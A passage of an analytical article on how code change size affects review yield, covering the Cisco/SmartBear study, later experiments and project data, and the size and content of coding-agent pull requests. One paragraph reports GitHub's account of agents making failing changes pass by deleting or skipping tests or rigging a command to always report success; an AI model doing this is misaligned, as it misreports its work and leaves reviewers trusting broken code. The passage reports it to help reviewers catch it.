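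If defects are evenly spread, fast reading still misses more of them. The yield in the table falls from 83 to 25 percent, and the fast reviewer leaves 45 defects per kLOC in the program where the slow one leaves 10. But if finds per hour are constant, people don't find more defects in an hour by reading slowly, and there is no reason to expect a sharp boundary. SmartBear wrote that its data show "exactly where the boundary is" between an acceptable amount of code and too much, but 15 divided by the reading rate declines smoothly as the rate rises, with no step at 400 or anywhere else.

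Extra lines that contain no defects, however, can lower the found density without lowering the yield. Suppose one change has 300 hand-written lines, and another has the same 300 lines plus 700 that a program generated correctly. A reviewer spends an hour on each, skips the generated lines in the second, and finds the same 15 defects both times. The found density is 50 per kLOC for the first change and 15 for the second, and the reading rates are 300 and 1,000 LOC per hour. The second review would look hasty and ineffective on SmartBear's charts, even though it has the same yield as the first.

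The Cisco data can't separate these two cases, because nobody knew how many defects the changes contained or where they were. Kemerer and Paulk measured yield, so their results are better evidence for reading slowly, and they point to a smaller effect.

### How the rule spread

Other people have stated the study's numbers more firmly as they repeated them. *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* (2020), a blog post, recommends keeping pull requests below 400 lines to ship as few bugs as possible, though it sensibly adds that the right number may differ between teams. It also states that defects found per hour start to fall above 300 lines, which contradicts the constant pace SmartBear reported. The white paper may have caused the mix-up, since the caption of its chart on reading speed refers to "500 lines of code" under review instead of 500 lines per hour.

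By 2026 the limit appeared in commercial guidance and software products. Shah (2026), in *Code Review Best Practices That Actually Scale*, lists 400 lines per pull request first among four limits. Hivel's *PRs > 400 LoC* documents a metric that flags every pull request above that size. Not every limit comes from the Cisco study. The Chromium browser project advises contributors to keep changes under 500 lines, including tests, reasoning that reviewers have to familiarise themselves with a change again after each round and that long changes tire them. It says that 200 lines of code with 600 lines of repetitive tests might be fine, even though the total exceeds 500.

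People now apply the study to AI-written code as well. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* compares the pull requests of two projects at a software firm, one of them written almost entirely with Claude Code. The post's full title includes the claim that the company now catches fewer bugs. The post measures how much larger the pull requests became, but not how many bugs reviewers caught in either project. The claim about bugs is a prediction from SmartBear's density chart.

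Direct tests of the advice to keep pull requests small have given mixed results. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found that smaller pull requests were not accepted or merged any sooner. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) grouped pull requests by the number of files changed and measured how often those in each group were involved in later bugs. Pull requests with two or three files had the highest rate, above 60 percent. The rate was 35 percent for those with ten files and above 59 percent for those with more than twenty.

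Under the simplest version of the rule, the smallest pull requests should do best. But the association was weak (0.095 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible), and the number of files is a crude measure of size. Programmers may also make two-file changes in the most fragile parts of a system, so the result, like SmartBear's densities, is weak evidence about yield.

### Two statistics without a traceable source

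Two more precise sets of figures now circulate alongside the Cisco results. In the first, which appears in the article by del Águila, the detection rate falls steadily with size:

| Lines in the change | Claimed detection rate |
|---|---|
| Under 100 | 87% |
| 100 to 300 | 78% |
| 300 to 600 | 65% |
| 600 to 1,000 | 42% |
| Over 1,000 | 28% |

Del Águila's series can't be a result of the Cisco study, because SmartBear did not measure detection rates. A reader could easily think it is, since Del Águila introduces it just after mentioning SmartBear's 2,500 reviews and unnamed "subsequent research". Del Águila names no other source, and the numbers don't appear to come from any published study.

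It is also unclear what these percentages measure. Taken literally, reviewers "catch defects in" 87 percent of changes under 100 lines, which would mean that nearly nine in ten small changes contain a defect that reviewers notice. SmartBear's reviewers found nothing in 61 percent of their reviews, even with a very broad definition of a defect. If the percentages are meant as the share of defects found in changes of five different sizes, measuring them would have taken a large experiment with seeded defects or years of tracking, and either would be well known in this field.

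An online textbook chapter on Tobias Dürschmid's website states that 66 to 75 percent of all defects are detected in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines, and that detection drops sharply above that size. The chapter attributes this to *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* (Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues, 2025), a study of 212,687 pull requests from 82 open-source repositories.

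That study exists, and the counts of pull requests and repositories match, but its abstract describes a different kind of research. Mariotto and colleagues had a language model score the quality of the pull requests on six software engineering competencies. They then compared how six models rewrote pull request descriptions and asked 38 professionals to judge some of the results. The abstract doesn't report defect counts or a breakdown by size, so it doesn't support the figure of 66 to 75 percent.

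Even if correct, a figure of this kind is the share of all the defects found that were in mid-sized pull requests. A yield is the share of the defects present in those pull requests that reviewers found. Suppose that reviewers on a project find 100 defects in a year, 70 of them in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines and 30 in larger ones. If the mid-sized pull requests contained 700 defects and the larger ones contained 40, the yields were 10 percent and 75 percent. The statistic for the mid-sized pull requests would still be 70 percent, and a reader would wrongly conclude that reviewers work best at that size.

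A share like this mainly reflects how the code is distributed across pull request sizes. A project that submits most of its code in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines will find most of its defects there, however well people review, and finding few defects above 400 lines may only mean that few pull requests were that long. When the figure is repeated, it is easily confused with a yield, which is the proportion of the defects present that reviewers catch. *Code Review Practices*, an anonymous study guide, gives a similar range as a yield, with reviews catching "60-75% of defects in PRs under 400 lines", but cites no source.

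## Why larger changes are harder to check

Many defects are visible only when a reader compares two lines that each look fine alone. The search model, in which size has no effect of its own, doesn't cover these defects because it assumes that a reader can recognise a defect by looking at one line for long enough.

### A defect in two places

Suppose someone changes the online shop again, this time with the description "Add free shipping for large orders." The change touches the page that shows the basket and the function that calculates the charge, with several other files in between:

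```
 basket_page.py
+    if total >= 50:
+        show("Your order ships free")

 shipping.py
+    if total > 50:
+        return 0
     return 5
```

Either condition would be fine alone, since the description doesn't say what counts as a large order, but the two conflict when an order comes to exactly $50. The customer is promised free shipping and then charged $5. A reviewer can't find the defect by reading either line alone. They have to remember the `>=` when they reach the `>`, which is easy if the two files are next to each other and hard if 400 lines of other code separate them.

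*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) defines a delocalized defect as one that a reader can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code.

### What a reviewer has to do

A reviewer first needs to know what the change is for. In a two-line change, each line either serves the stated purpose or is a mistake. A 900-line change often does several things, and the description may leave some of them out. The reviewer then can't tell whether an unexpected line is a mistake or part of something the author didn't mention.

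The reviewer also has to choose which file to read first. GitHub and Gerrit, another common review tool, list the changed files alphabetically, which has little to do with how the code works. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, and only 10 percent considered this the best order, according to a summary in *Does Order Matter?* by the same researchers. Many reviewers start with the largest file, the tests or a file that the description mentions, but others start at the top of the list.

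Reviewers may give little attention to the last files in a 20-file change, whereas the order hardly matters when there are only two. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) reanalysed 219,476 pull requests and found about 16 percent fewer comments on each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file gets about half as many comments as the first.

A file's position in the review can also affect whether reviewers find its defects. In a controlled experiment with 106 participants, Fregnan and colleagues planted two unrelated defects in two files and varied which file came first. The order made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64 percent lower when its file came last. A drop of that size would reduce a 60 percent chance to about 35 percent. *Does Order Matter?* misreports this result, saying that defects in the first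 file were 64 percent more likely to be found.

A reviewer has to keep earlier parts of a change in mind while reading the rest. Working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, has a small capacity. *Theoretical basis for code presentation* (2025) explains that information in working memory fades quickly unless the person makes an effort to keep it, and that new information pushes it out. People partly get around the limit by chunking, or combining several items into one. Someone who knows the shop's code can remember "free from $50" as a single item, while a newcomer has to remember a variable, a comparison sign and a number. In a long change, even an expert will have forgotten some details by the time they matter.

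Finally, the reviewer has to check the parts against each other. Each of n parts can form a pair with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so

number of pairs = n(n − 1)/2

A change with 3 parts has 3 possible pairs, one with 15 parts has 105, and one with 21 parts has 210. The reviewer doesn't need to compare every pair, because most parts of a change are unrelated. If each part were related to exactly two others, the number of related pairs would equal the number of parts, and so would grow no faster than the change. But the review tool doesn't mark the related pairs, so the reviewer has to recognise them among all the others, often after scrolling past one of the two parts.

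### An experiment with small and larger changes

Baum and colleagues measured how much this matters. They asked developers to review three real changes from the history of jEdit, an open-source text editor, in a web page that resembled an ordinary review tool. A small change came first, as a warm-up, and two larger ones followed in random order. The larger ones already contained three defects, and the researchers added more, ranging from misspelled messages to a fault that could make the program stall. They counted only faults in the program's behaviour, so comments on style could not inflate the results as they may have at Cisco.

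Of the 50 people who finished all three reviews, 46 were professionals, 40 had at least three years of professional experience, and none had contributed to jEdit. They had no time limit. The yields and reading rates in this table are calculated from the averages that Baum and colleagues report.

| | Small change | Larger change A | Larger change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Separate parts | 3 | 15 | 21 |
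| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Defects that span several parts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Reading rate (LOC per hour) | 220 | 1,230 | 520 |
| Yield, all defects | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Yield, defects within one part | 50% | 35% | 41% |
| Yield, defects that span several parts | 76% | 35% | 21% |

Reviewers found 59 percent of the defects in the small change and 35 percent in the larger ones. They also found fewer defects per hour in the larger changes, 9.5 compared with 15.7 in the small one.

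These averages depend on which defects the researchers planted. For a fairer comparison, they gave both the small change and change A the same type of defect, a function call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, the function expected a column's old position and then its new one, but the call passed the new one first. A reader can see this only by comparing the call with the function's definition. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76 percent) found the swapped values. Change A contained two such swaps, and reviewers found them 35 percent of the time.

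Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Among the 25 people who reviewed change A straight after the small one, ten found the swap in the small change but missed the first of the two swaps in change A, and nobody did the opposite. If the defect had been equally hard to find in both places, each of these ten people would have been as likely to miss it in the small change as in change A, and the chance of all ten missing it in change A would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. However, the swaps were in different functions, so the surrounding code may account for some of the difference.

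### Attention, comparison and fatigue

The reviewers did worse, perhaps because they gave each line less attention, found the parts harder to compare or became tired. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations, but its data provide some evidence about each.

Reviewers read the larger changes faster, at 520 and 1,230 LOC per hour, compared with about 220 for the small change. The experiment therefore can't show how change size affects defect detection when reading speed stays the same. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that faster reading or lower motivation could explain the drop in detection as well as mental load could. Of everything they recorded about the participants, review time had the strongest link with the number of defects found.

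Speed in lines per hour can't fully explain the share of defects that reviewers find, though, because they read change A more than twice as fast as change B and found the same share in both. Much of change A was moved code, which a reader can check quickly. Change B was shorter but had more complicated logic.

The last two rows of the table suggest that reviewers missed more defects in larger changes partly because they compared different parts of the code less well. The yield for defects within one part was 9 to 15 percentage points lower in the larger changes, while the yield for defects that span several parts was 41 to 55 points lower. We would expect this if reviewers lose track of how distant parts fit together. But only six of the defects spanned several parts, and skimming could also explain the difference, since people who skim may stop comparing parts before they stop reading lines.

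A memory test gives more direct evidence. After the reviews, 45 of the participants memorised sequences of three to seven letters, solving a sum after each letter, and scored a point for every letter they recalled correctly. Their scores had a correlation of 0.24 with the number of defects they found that span several parts of the code, and of −0.01 with the number of other defects they found (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). A good working memory seemed necessary for finding many of the defects that span parts, but plenty of people with high scores found few of them.

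If overloaded working memory caused the drop in yield, the drop from the small change to the larger ones should also have been greater for people with low memory scores. Baum and colleagues checked this and found no significant difference. Working memory probably helps people find defects that span parts, but the experiment doesn't show that it explains the effect of size.

The main sign of fatigue was shorter reviews. Participants spent 30 minutes on the first of the two larger changes and found an average of 3.7 defects. They spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0, which is slightly more per hour. They were also no worse at spotting the swapped values in change A, which they found 34 percent of the time when they reviewed it before the other larger change and 36 percent when they reviewed it after. Because the small change always came first, fatigue could have lowered the results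 for both larger ones, but these figures make it unlikely to be the main cause.

However, the 50 people who finished may have been unusually persistent. Another 37 gave up during one of the larger reviews, and on average they had done worse on the small change. At work, a reviewer who wants to stop can approve the change instead. The median session also lasted 84 minutes, less than the two hours after which Fagan's inspectors tired, so the study is weak evidence of how a reviewer performs in the fourth hour of a very large change.

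### Does a better order help?

If comparing distant parts is hard, a tool could help by placing related parts next to each other. Baum and colleagues had proposed rules for ordering the parts, such as grouping related parts as closely as possible and giving information before the reader needs it. In the experiment, they showed the parts of the larger changes either in one of the best orders under these rules or in one of the worst. Some orders kept each file's parts together, and others mixed parts from different files.

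The results were inconclusive. The median reviewer found 10.1 defects per hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but individual results varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The most realistic comparison, between good and bad orders that kept files together, had medians of 8.7 and 5.5, which was also not a significant difference. When the orders mixed files, the median was higher for the good order but the mean was higher for the bad one.

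The experiment was also too small for this question. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, but they got only 50 and had to split them into three groups. Of the 37 people who gave up, 23 did so while looking at one of the worse orders. If bad orders drove out the reviewers who would have struggled most, the remaining results understate the harm. Twenty-six participants rated the change in the worse order as more complicated, and 13 said the opposite. So a good order may well make reading easier, but nobody has yet shown that it helps reviewers find more defects.

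### What project records add

Records of everyday reviews cover far more changes than an experiment can, but they lack a count of the defects present. *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) examined 28,127 reviews of changes from 2013 at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The researchers traced later bug fixes back to these changes and concluded that 54 percent of the reviews had missed a bug. The figure is probably too high, because Mozilla's tracker doesn't distinguish bug reports from requests for new features, and the researchers counted both as bugs.

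In the project as a whole and in each of its three largest modules, reviewers were more likely to miss a bug when a change was larger or touched more files. This held after adjusting for the reviewer's experience and queue of waiting reviews, which were also linked to missed bugs. In the whole-project model, the coefficient for the logarithm of size is 0.102. If that is the natural logarithm, doubling the number of lines raises the estimated probability of a missed bug by 0.102 × ln 2, or about 7 percentage points.

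A larger change is more likely to have a defect left after review, even if reviewers find the same share of the defects. Suppose they leave an average of one defect per 100 lines, scattered at random. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − exp(−lines/100), which is 29 percent for a change of 34 lines, the median in the study, and 97 percent for one of 340. The increase in the Mozilla data was smaller, about 23 percentage points for a tenfold increase in size. The study is good evidence that approved large changes are riskier, but not that reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in them.

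The effect of review on later bugs is also hard to isolate because those bugs depend on many related factors. In *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated an earlier analysis of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and extended it to Google's Chrome browser. One of their measures counted reviews faster than 200 lines of code per hour. The apparent effects of review varied between releases and with the choice of variables, and models without any review measures fitted the data at least as well. A component's size, its earlier defects and who had written it predicted later bugs more reliably than the review measures did.

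Dos Santos and Nunes (2018), in *Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development*, analysed 8,329 reviews by 201 developers at a company that makes an operating system for routers and switches. As changes grew, a smaller share of the invited reviewers took part, and those who did wrote fewer comments per 100 lines. Reviews of changes with 601 to 800 lines took only twice as many days as reviews of changes a tenth that size. The researchers suggest that large changes intimidate reviewers.

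Some of these results would appear even if reviewers read large changes as carefully as small ones. Dos Santos and Nunes counted every vote as a comment, so two reviewers who merely approve a change produce ten "comments" per 100 lines if it has 20 lines, and one if it has 200. The company's tool also automatically invited people who had recently changed the same files, so a change to many files may have brought in more people with little interest in it, lowering the participation rate. The number of days a review stays open includes waiting, so it doesn't measure reading time. The results fit the idea that attention per line falls as changes get larger, but how much it falls is uncertain. Above about 600 lines, the number of comments per 100 lines stopped falling.

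The open-source data in *Does Order Matter?* support the same conclusion. Across 330,343 pull requests, each additional file lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by 8.7 percent. Ten additional files would lower those odds by about 60 percent, since 0.913¹⁰ is about 0.4.

In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) studied whether review comments at Microsoft were less useful on larger changes. They interviewed seven developers about comments on their own changes and used the answers to build a program that classifies comments as useful or not, mainly by whether the author then altered the code nearby. The program classified about two-thirds of 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews as useful, and the share fell as the number of files in a change rose. Czerwonka and colleagues, also at Microsoft, say that the decrease became noticeable only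 at 20 files or more.

Developers rarely found a reviewer's questions about how their code works useful, so the decline in the share of useful comments may mean that reviewers had more trouble understanding large changes. Bosu and colleagues suggest this, and add that reviewers may skim large changes and raise false alarms. But the share can also fall when reviewers find just as many defects and ask more questions. Familiarity with the code made a much bigger difference than size. Between 65 and 71 percent of comments were useful when the reviewer had reviewed the file before, compared with 32 to 37 percent when they had not. A change to many files is more likely to include some the reviewer has never seen, which could account for part of the apparent effect of size.

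### Changes beyond the range of the experiment

The "large" changes in the experiment by Baum and colleagues had 233 and 490 lines, and the researchers chose them to have about as many files as a typical commercial review. Many agent-written changes are far larger, so applying the results to them is extrapolation. The Mozilla data doesn't cover changes that large either, because Kononenko and colleagues removed all changes of more than 650 lines as outliers.

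The experiment doesn't show whether the yield would keep falling as changes grow or level off because reviewers still catch the most obvious defects. Change B had half as many lines as change A and twice as many possible pairs of parts, but the yields were the same, so neither count predicts yield well. At several thousand lines, reviewers may also check only the tests or a few risky files instead of reading the whole change. Their yield would then depend mostly on what they chose to read.

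Conditions also differed from ordinary work because the participants didn't know the program, couldn't open the rest of its code or ask the author questions, and faced many more defects per line than usual. Someone reviewing a familiar system might cope better with a large change, but reviewers who expect few defects may stop looking sooner.

The experiment's main limitation on the question of dividing changes is that it compared different changes. The small one was small because its task was simple, not because someone had split up a larger change. Baum and colleagues ask what happens when smaller changes require an "unnatural" division of the work. If the basket page and the shipping function end up in separate pull requests, each is quicker to read, but a reviewer who sees only one of them can't find the defect. Answering this question requires experiments in which people review the same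 change whole and divided, such as the one with 28 developers in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*.

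## How large agent-written changes are and what they contain

The size of changes written by coding agents matters if reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in larger changes. Reported sizes differ between agents, and they also depend on which repositories researchers studied and how they counted lines.

### Agents and people on GitHub

Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that carry an agent's account name, branch name or signature. Researchers mostly use the part that covers repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by users, a rough sign of popularity). This part has 33,596 pull requests by five agents, but 65 percent come from OpenAI Codex, so averages for "agents" largely reflect Codex.

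*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 31,268 pull requests from five agents with 6,135 human ones and found that, with the agents pooled, the two groups were about the same size. The median change was 90 lines for agents and 88 for humans, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents' changes touched slightly fewer files, with a median of three compared with four for humans.

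In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) used the same dataset but found that human changes were larger. They compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones using Cliff's delta, which is the share of human-agent pairs in which the human change is larger minus the share in which it is smaller. For lines changed, the delta was 0.32, so a random human pull request would be larger than a random agent one about 66 percent of the time, ignoring ties.

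Part of this gap may come from how Ogenrwot and Businge counted lines. They added up the lines in every commit (a saved step of the work) within a pull request, so a line that the author later rewrote counts more than once. Human pull requests usually had more commits, which inflates their measured size.

The differences are much bigger when the agents are separated. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) gives a median for each agent in AIDev and for 4,027 human pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compares 2,275 merged agent pull requests in Python projects with the same number by people, matched by repository and period. The last column converts the second paper's Cliff's deltas into the chance that a randomly chosen agent change is larger than a randomly chosen human one.

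| Author | Median lines changed (Kraishan) | Chance of being larger than a human change (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 495 | 64% |
| Cursor | 96 | 48% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 41% |
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 45% |
| Devin | 61 | 63% |
| People | 52 | |

In the matched comparison, changes by Claude Code and Devin were larger than human ones, and changes by Copilot were smaller. The differences for Codex and Cursor were negligible, as was the overall difference. But Copilot's median in the other column is higher than the human one, possibly because people in the repositories where Copilot works make larger changes than people elsewhere. Matching by repository would account for this.

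Kraishan's sample had only 459 pull requests by Claude Code, but a much larger one gives a similar result. For *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) collected about 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025, including many from repositories with no stars. The median size was 376 lines for Claude Code and about 60 for people, while Codex was close to the human median. Sizes varied so much that a random human change would be larger than a random Claude Code change about three times in ten.

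*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), the most recent comparison, covers 114,134 pull requests in 391 Java repositories. The median length was 93 lines for pull requests written with an agent's support and 52 for the rest, and the median number of files was three in both groups. Codex, Copilot and Claude Code each account for roughly a third of the agent-supported pull requests. Claude Code's share is far higher than in AIDev, and this alone could raise the median length.

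These comparisons don't show that one agent writes more lines than another for the same task, because developers choose which agent gets which task. Popescu and colleagues suggest that developers may use Codex for simpler work, or read its code in a chat window before it becomes a pull request. Whatever the reason, a typical change by most agents is within SmartBear's limit of 200 lines. Claude Code's two medians, 376 and 495 lines, are on either side of SmartBear's maximum of 400.

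### Growth inside companies

As agents have spread, Meta has reported the fastest growth in change size of any large company in this literature. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that the significant lines of code per diff landed (merged) by a human rose by 105.9 percent in a year. The number of diffs per developer per month rose by 51 percent, and the researchers attribute more than 80 percent of that rise to agents.

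If both figures cover the same changes, each developer's monthly output roughly tripled (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Reviewers who used to read 200 lines per hour would have to read more than 600 per hour to review it all in the same time.

DX, which sells software for measuring developers' work, has data from over 400 companies. According to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), the median pull request grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. This 64 percent increase, which DX also gives in a later newsletter, is well short of the near doubling in the headline.

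DX attributes the growth to AI, but its data can't establish this. Reock acknowledges in *State of AI Impact in Engineering* that no comparison group remains, because more than 90 percent of developers now use AI. Reock lists several plausible causes: models write verbose code, agents add more than the task requires, and developers are tempted to ask for more at once. Slower builds and tests may also encourage developers to make larger changes. In DX's surveys, developers' agreement that they work in small steps fell more than any other measure of their experience.

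The software firm Lunar Logic compared two of its own projects, which were similar in complexity and team size. In the first, programmers wrote the code with some help from autocomplete and ChatGPT, and in the second, Claude Code wrote nearly all of it. *We 3.5x’d Our Pull Requests with AI* gives these sizes, counting added and removed lines:

| | Mostly human-written | Written with Claude Code |
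|---|---|---|
| Median | 66 lines | 210 lines |
| Mean | 232 lines | 817 lines |
| Size exceeded by the largest tenth | 600 lines | 1,799 lines |
| Tiny pull requests | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 |
| Large pull requests | 13% | 33% |

The post's author had expected a tenfold increase, based on conversations with colleagues, and corrected that claim after seeing the data. Lunar Logic did not measure missed bugs, despite the post's title. The comparison covers only two projects, so some of the difference in size could also come from differences in the work itself.

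### The median and the largest tenth

At 200 LOC per hour, a pull request of DX's median size, 72 lines, takes 22 minutes to read, compared with 13 minutes for one of 44 lines. The median doesn't show how much of the code is in larger pull requests, which may contain most of it.

In Lunar Logic's figures for the Claude Code project, the median pull request had 210 changed lines and the mean was 817. The post appears to count pull requests over 500 lines as large. If so, another 17 percent had between 210 and 500 lines, and all the pull requests up to 500 lines contribute at most 0.5 × 210 + 0.17 × 500 = 190 lines to the mean. The remaining third therefore contained at least about 77 percent of all changed lines.

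If defects are spread evenly over the lines, at least 77 percent of them are also in pull requests of over 500 lines. The share of the project's defects that reviewers find then depends mostly on how well they read those large changes.

Having fewer tiny pull requests raises the median even if nobody writes a larger change, but it can't explain much of the rise in the mean. If tiny pull requests in the first project had dropped from 20 to 5 percent and nothing else had changed, the mean would have risen from 232 lines to only about 276. The rest of the increase to 817 must come from larger changes. Some of the missing one-line fixes may now be part of those changes, which would make them more tangled as well as longer.

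The share of a team's code that arrives in large changes is a better guide to whether agents have made its reviews harder than the median or mean change size. The median can look normal even when the largest tenth of changes is a serious problem. A few enormous changes, like Lunar Logic's largest, which had more than 30,000 lines, can raise the mean and make ordinary reviews look worse than they are.

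### Repeated code and missed reuse

Agents often write code that the project already has. In that respect, their code is probably harder to check, line for line, than human code, which adds to the difficulty of reviewing large changes.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for this in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. Searching for identical text would miss most cases, since an agent tends to write the same logic in different words. The researchers instead used a model that turns each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. They compared every new function f in a pull request with every function g already in the project and kept the highest similarity:

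redundancy of a pull request = highest cos(v(f), v(g)) over all pairs of f and g

Here v is the embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Before calculating the score, the researchers excluded functions that had only been moved or renamed. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

Because the score is a maximum, a pull request with ten new functions will tend to score higher than one with two, even if its functions are no more repetitive. The result also comes from a single project, but it fits practitioners' complaints. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that agents write new helper functions without checking whether an equivalent exists, and that other agents then copy the duplicates.

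In the online shop, an agent might be asked to show "Your order ships free" on the basket page. It writes a new function that checks `total >= 50`, although `shipping.py` already has a function that decides when shipping is free. Even if both functions give the same result today, someone who later raises the minimum to $60 may change only one of them.

Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion-detection program on the review comments and found less anger and disgust in comments on agents' pull requests than in comments on human ones. They suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful. The study measured only the tone of comments, so GitHub goes beyond it in telling readers that reviewers feel better about approving such code. The milder tone may simply mean that people are less annoyed by a program than by a colleague.

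### Problems outside the change

Reading a change more slowly doesn't help a reviewer notice that it duplicates code elsewhere in the project. In the shop, if the agent's change touches only the basket page, `shipping.py` doesn't appear in the review tool. To find the duplicate, the reviewer has to know the rest of the project or search it.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often reviewers point to code that a change does not touch. A program extracted the names of files, functions and classes from 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories, then looked up each name in the project as it was before the change. In 6.5 percent of the comments, a name matched something outside the change. In one case, the reviewer of an agent's documentation edit recommended a function that another file already defined.

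Such comments were more common in larger projects. The odds rose by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, which would raise a rate of 6.5 percent to 8.6 percent. A large project contains more names that could match by accident, so Farrag also looked the names up in unrelated projects of similar size and found that accidental matches didn't explain the increase.

Human pull requests in the same repositories drew similar comments, and the study found no robust difference between agents and people. Farrag had expected agents to need more such pointers, because an agent works only from the parts of a project that it is given or finds. Many of the agents' pull requests came from the accounts of developers who knew the project well and may have corrected such problems before submitting them.

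The 6.5 percent figure is probably an underestimate of how often reviewers refer to other code, because the program misses comments that describe that code without naming it. It is also a poor measure of how often the problems occur, because a reviewer who doesn't know about an existing function can't mention it. Baum and colleagues' participants couldn't open the rest of the code, so their results don't cover this kind of problem either.

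### Tests, documentation and boilerplate

Other lines in agents' changes, such as documentation and tests, need less attention. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, 12 percent of agents' pull requests were mainly documentation and 7 percent mainly tests. Both types were among the four most common for agents, but routine maintenance and build changes took their place in the top four for humans. Popescu and colleagues found documentation files in nearly half of Claude Code's pull requests.

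Agents also often include tests in changes with another main purpose. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a study by Hora and colleagues of over 48,000 agent commits, in which 23 percent of agent commits changed test files, compared with 13 percent of human commits. Agents also used more mocks, which are simple stand-ins for real components such as a payment service.

A reviewer can read a long list of similar tests faster than the same number of lines of new logic. A wrong test usually does less direct harm than a wrong calculation, and boilerplate (standard code that follows a fixed pattern) contains few decisions to check. As in the Cisco data, reading many lines per hour in a change made up of tests or boilerplate may not mean the reviewer was careless.

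Tests become a problem when reviewers rely on them to trust the rest of the change. An agent that misunderstands free shipping for "orders of $50 or more" may write a test that requires a shipping charge on an order of exactly $50, and the wrong code will then pass. A test that uses a mock can also pass even though the real component behaves differently. More tests therefore justify reading the logic faster only if someone has checked what they test.

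GitHub describes how an agent can get a failing change to pass the automated checks by removing tests, skipping them or altering a command so that it always reports success. This may take only one line among hundreds. GitHub advises reviewers to look first at how the checks are configured and to block any unexplained change that weakens them.

### How well descriptions match the code

A reviewer who trusts the description of a change can read the code faster, because the description explains what each part is for. By the available measures, agents describe their changes about as well as people do. Ogenrwot and Businge used two models to measure how similar descriptions were to the changed code, and both models gave agents a slightly higher average similarity than people (0.94 compared with 0.93, and 0.83 compared with 0.78).

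Pham and Ghaleb found that agents described single commits better than people did (median similarity of 0.72 compared with 0.68), but people were slightly better at summarising whole pull requests (0.88 compared with 0.86). The pull request measure compares the description with the commit messages, not the code, so an agent that makes the same mistake in both would still score well.

Similarity scores also can't show whether a description is right about the details. "Orders of $50 or more ship free" would probably score nearly the same against `total > 50` as against the correct `total >= 50`, because both conditions are about the same subject. A description with a high score can help a reviewer find their way around a change, but the code may still not do what the description says.

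### Code that does not last

Pham and Ghaleb followed new functions and classes in three programming languages and found that later commits removed 7.3 percent of those written by agents and 4.1 percent of those written by humans. The removed agent code had lasted a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for the removed human code.

Popescu and colleagues checked 1,560 commits by each agent and by people three days, one week and three weeks later. Human commits were the most likely to have all their new lines intact, but the differences were very small, with Cliff's deltas between 0.05 and 0.14. Kraishan counted commits to the main file of each change over the following 90 days and found that agents' changes needed no more follow-up work per line than people's. Claude Code's changes had far fewer follow-up commits per line than people's, partly because dividing by the number of lines favours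 large changes.

Code may be removed quickly because it was bad, because the project was moving fast, or because the developer was trying out ideas. Reviewers can't tell in advance which 7 percent of the code will be gone within a week, so they can't choose to spend less time on it. The other 93 percent stayed in the project for as long as the researchers tracked it.

### Defects and security flaws

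Recent studies mostly don't find that agent-written code contains many more defects per line than human-written code. If it did, reviewers would need to read it more slowly to leave the same number undetected.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the faulty lines. In every period they examined, agents' pull requests were less likely than human ones to have introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and even then it was negligible in size.

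Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns that often indicate a security flaw, such as a password written into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5 percent, but its changes were far longer, so there were more lines where such patterns could appear. Per line, all the differences between agents and people were negligible.

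Kraishan also looked for reverts within 90 days of merging:

| Author | Changes followed by a revert |
|---|---|
| Devin | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| People | 11.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |

Only the figures for Devin and Codex differed significantly from the human figure. The method is rough because it counts any commit to the change's main file with a message that looks like a revert, even though that commit may have undone a different change to the same file.

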